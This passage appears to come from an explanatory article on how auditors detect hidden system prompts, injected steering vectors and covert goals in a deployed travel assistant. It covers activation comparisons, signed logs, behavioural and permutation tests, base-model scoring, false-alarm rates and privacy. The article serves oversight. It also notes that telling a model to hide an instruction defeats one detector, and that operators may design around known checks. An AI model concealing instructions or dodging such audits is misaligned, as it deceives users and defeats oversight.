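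To find a vector that the operator added, the auditor can run a clean copy of the model on the logged conversation, including the reply, and compare its activations with the recorded ones layer by layer. They will match until the layer where the operator added the vector. At that layer, the difference is the vector multiplied by its injection strength. This comparison requires recordings from that layer at the tokens that received the vector.

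The auditor still has to find out what the vector does. Matching it against a library may fail, as with any injected vector, so it is better to add the vector to the clean copy and repeat the test with swapped chain names. A system vector isn't itself evidence of deception, since an operator could use one to supply exactly the prompt the operator declared. The auditor should therefore compare the model's rankings under the vector with its rankings under the declared text.

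### Simpler checks

Several other checks need no activations:

| Check | What the auditor needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published prompt | The published text | Any difference from the live prompt |
| Signed prompt log | A signature from trusted software | Injected vectors and changed weights |
| Behavioural test | Many queries to the live system | Biases that the auditor did not think to test |
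| Test for a given prompt | The declared prompt and the same model | Changes that rarely affect the replies tested |
| Scoring replies with a base model | Replies and two descriptions of the possible prompt | Instructions that neither description covers |

To keep a signed log, the operator's software computes a hash of each prompt (a short code that changes if the text changes) and signs it together with the time of the request. An auditor later given the prompt can recompute the hash and check that it matches. This would catch an outdated published prompt, as in the Grok case. But it doesn't prove that the model received the text unless the signature comes from software that feeds the model and is outside the operator's control.

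Behavioural tests are the most direct check on whether customers get biased rankings, but smaller biases take more queries to detect. Suppose chain X should come first in half of the comparisons with swapped names. At the usual 5% significance level, an auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting a bias needs about 20 comparisons if X actually comes first 80% of the time, and about 780 if it comes first 55% of the time.

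An auditor can also use a statistical test to check whether the live system is using a particular prompt. *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (2025) studies this problem. A permutation test is one standard method. Suppose the auditor counts how many of the first ten hotels in each reply belong to chain X. Four live replies give 4, 3, 5 and 4, an average of 4. Four replies from a clean copy with the declared prompt give 1, 2, 1 and 0, an average of 1.

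There are 70 ways to divide these eight numbers into two labelled groups of four, and only two of them give a difference of at least 3 in either direction. If the prompt had no effect, the probability of a result this extreme would be 2/70, or about 3%. If the auditor used a more general measure of the replies instead of counting hotels, they would not have to suspect chain X beforehand. But a harmless change to the prompt could also produce a significant result.

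An auditor can use the base-model method that Amram published in October 2026 without the operator's weights or the declared prompt. The model that scores the replies can also come from a different family. In the clearest case, which compared a system prompt giving the model a secret desire to harm the user with no system prompt, a base model from another family did nearly as well as the original model's own base version.

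The method is less reliable when the operator also tells the model to hide the instruction. Amram tried to distinguish the replies of a model prompted to love owls from those of one prompted to love eagles. When the models were also instructed not to mention their animal, the base model could no longer tell the replies apart. An instruction to favour chain X "and do not say so" might be hard to detect for the same reason, although it would still have to change the rankings to benefit the operator.

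An auditor who has the model and the exact wording of both possible prompts can compare how probable the replies are under each. In theory, no other test of the same replies separates the two prompts better. This would suit an auditor who has recovered a suspicious line and wants to know whether it was active in other conversations.

An operator who knows which checks to expect can try to design around them, so an auditor should combine several and keep some of the details private.

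### How many alarms would be right?

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when hidden adaptations are rare. Suppose auditors screen 10,000 deployed systems, of which 1% have a hidden adaptation. If the detector finds 84% of these, which is PRISM's rate for covert goals, and wrongly flags 2% of the honest systems, it will flag 84 systems with hidden adaptations and 198 honest ones.

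| | Hidden adaptation | No hidden adaptation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 84 | 198 | 282 |
| No alarm | 16 | 9,702 | 9,718 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 84 of the 282 alarms are right, or about 30%. In general, if p is the share of systems with a hidden adaptation, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise this share to 63%. If auditors examined only systems that had attracted complaints, and 10% of those had a hidden adaptation, the share would be 82% even at the original false-alarm rate.

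Both rates could be worse in practice. The 84% comes from prompts that the model was known to follow, and the 2% is an assumption. PRISM's average hallucination rate is also 2.0%, but that is the share of listed instructions with no support, not the share of honest systems that it would flag. If these errors were independent, about 10% of five-instruction lists would contain at least one invented instruction, though most invented instructions would probably have nothing to do with a hidden goal.

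A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. Suppose the auditor follows each alarm with a behavioural test that confirms 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones. About 76 real cases and 10 false ones remain, so 88% of the confirmed alarms are right. The improvement would be smaller if the same harmless feature caused false alarms in both checks.

Gressel and colleagues likewise warn against using PRISM as the only basis for punitive or high-stakes decisions and recommend human review or corroborating evidence. An alarm about the travel assistant would justify asking for its real prompt or running more comparisons, but not accusing the operator of fraud. A clean result would not prove that a system is honest either, given the 16 systems that were missed.

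### The privacy of prompts and users

Activation recordings raise the same privacy problems as transcripts. A guest might tell the travel assistant about an illness or a secret trip, and someone with the recordings could recover the exact message. Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that the data-protection rules for text should apply to them too.

They contrast this with a 2024 opinion in which Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model's weights are not personal data. That opinion concerns what a model retains from its training data, so it does not settle whether activations, which the model computes from a particular user's words, are personal data.

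Gressel and colleagues recommend that companies restrict access to activation logs, keep them as briefly as possible, and tell users about the monitoring where appropriate. They also warn that people could misuse systems like PRISM to extract proprietary prompts or inspect users' conversations without consent.

The auditor of the travel assistant can avoid most of the risk to guests by asking questions as invented customers. This would miss any adaptation the operator applies only to certain real customers, such as those with a history of expensive bookings. To cover those customers, the auditor could run a probe on the operator's premises and take away only the scores. But nobody could later check the scores or try a better method unless someone kept the recordings.

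Averaging activations over many conversations would also hide most details about individual guests, but it would not hide the operator's prompt, because the instructions are the same in every conversation and remain in the average. An operator who hands over prompt-token activations therefore gains little confidentiality by withholding the text. If the auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement, reading the prompt and checking it against the activations would give a clearer answer and reveal little more.
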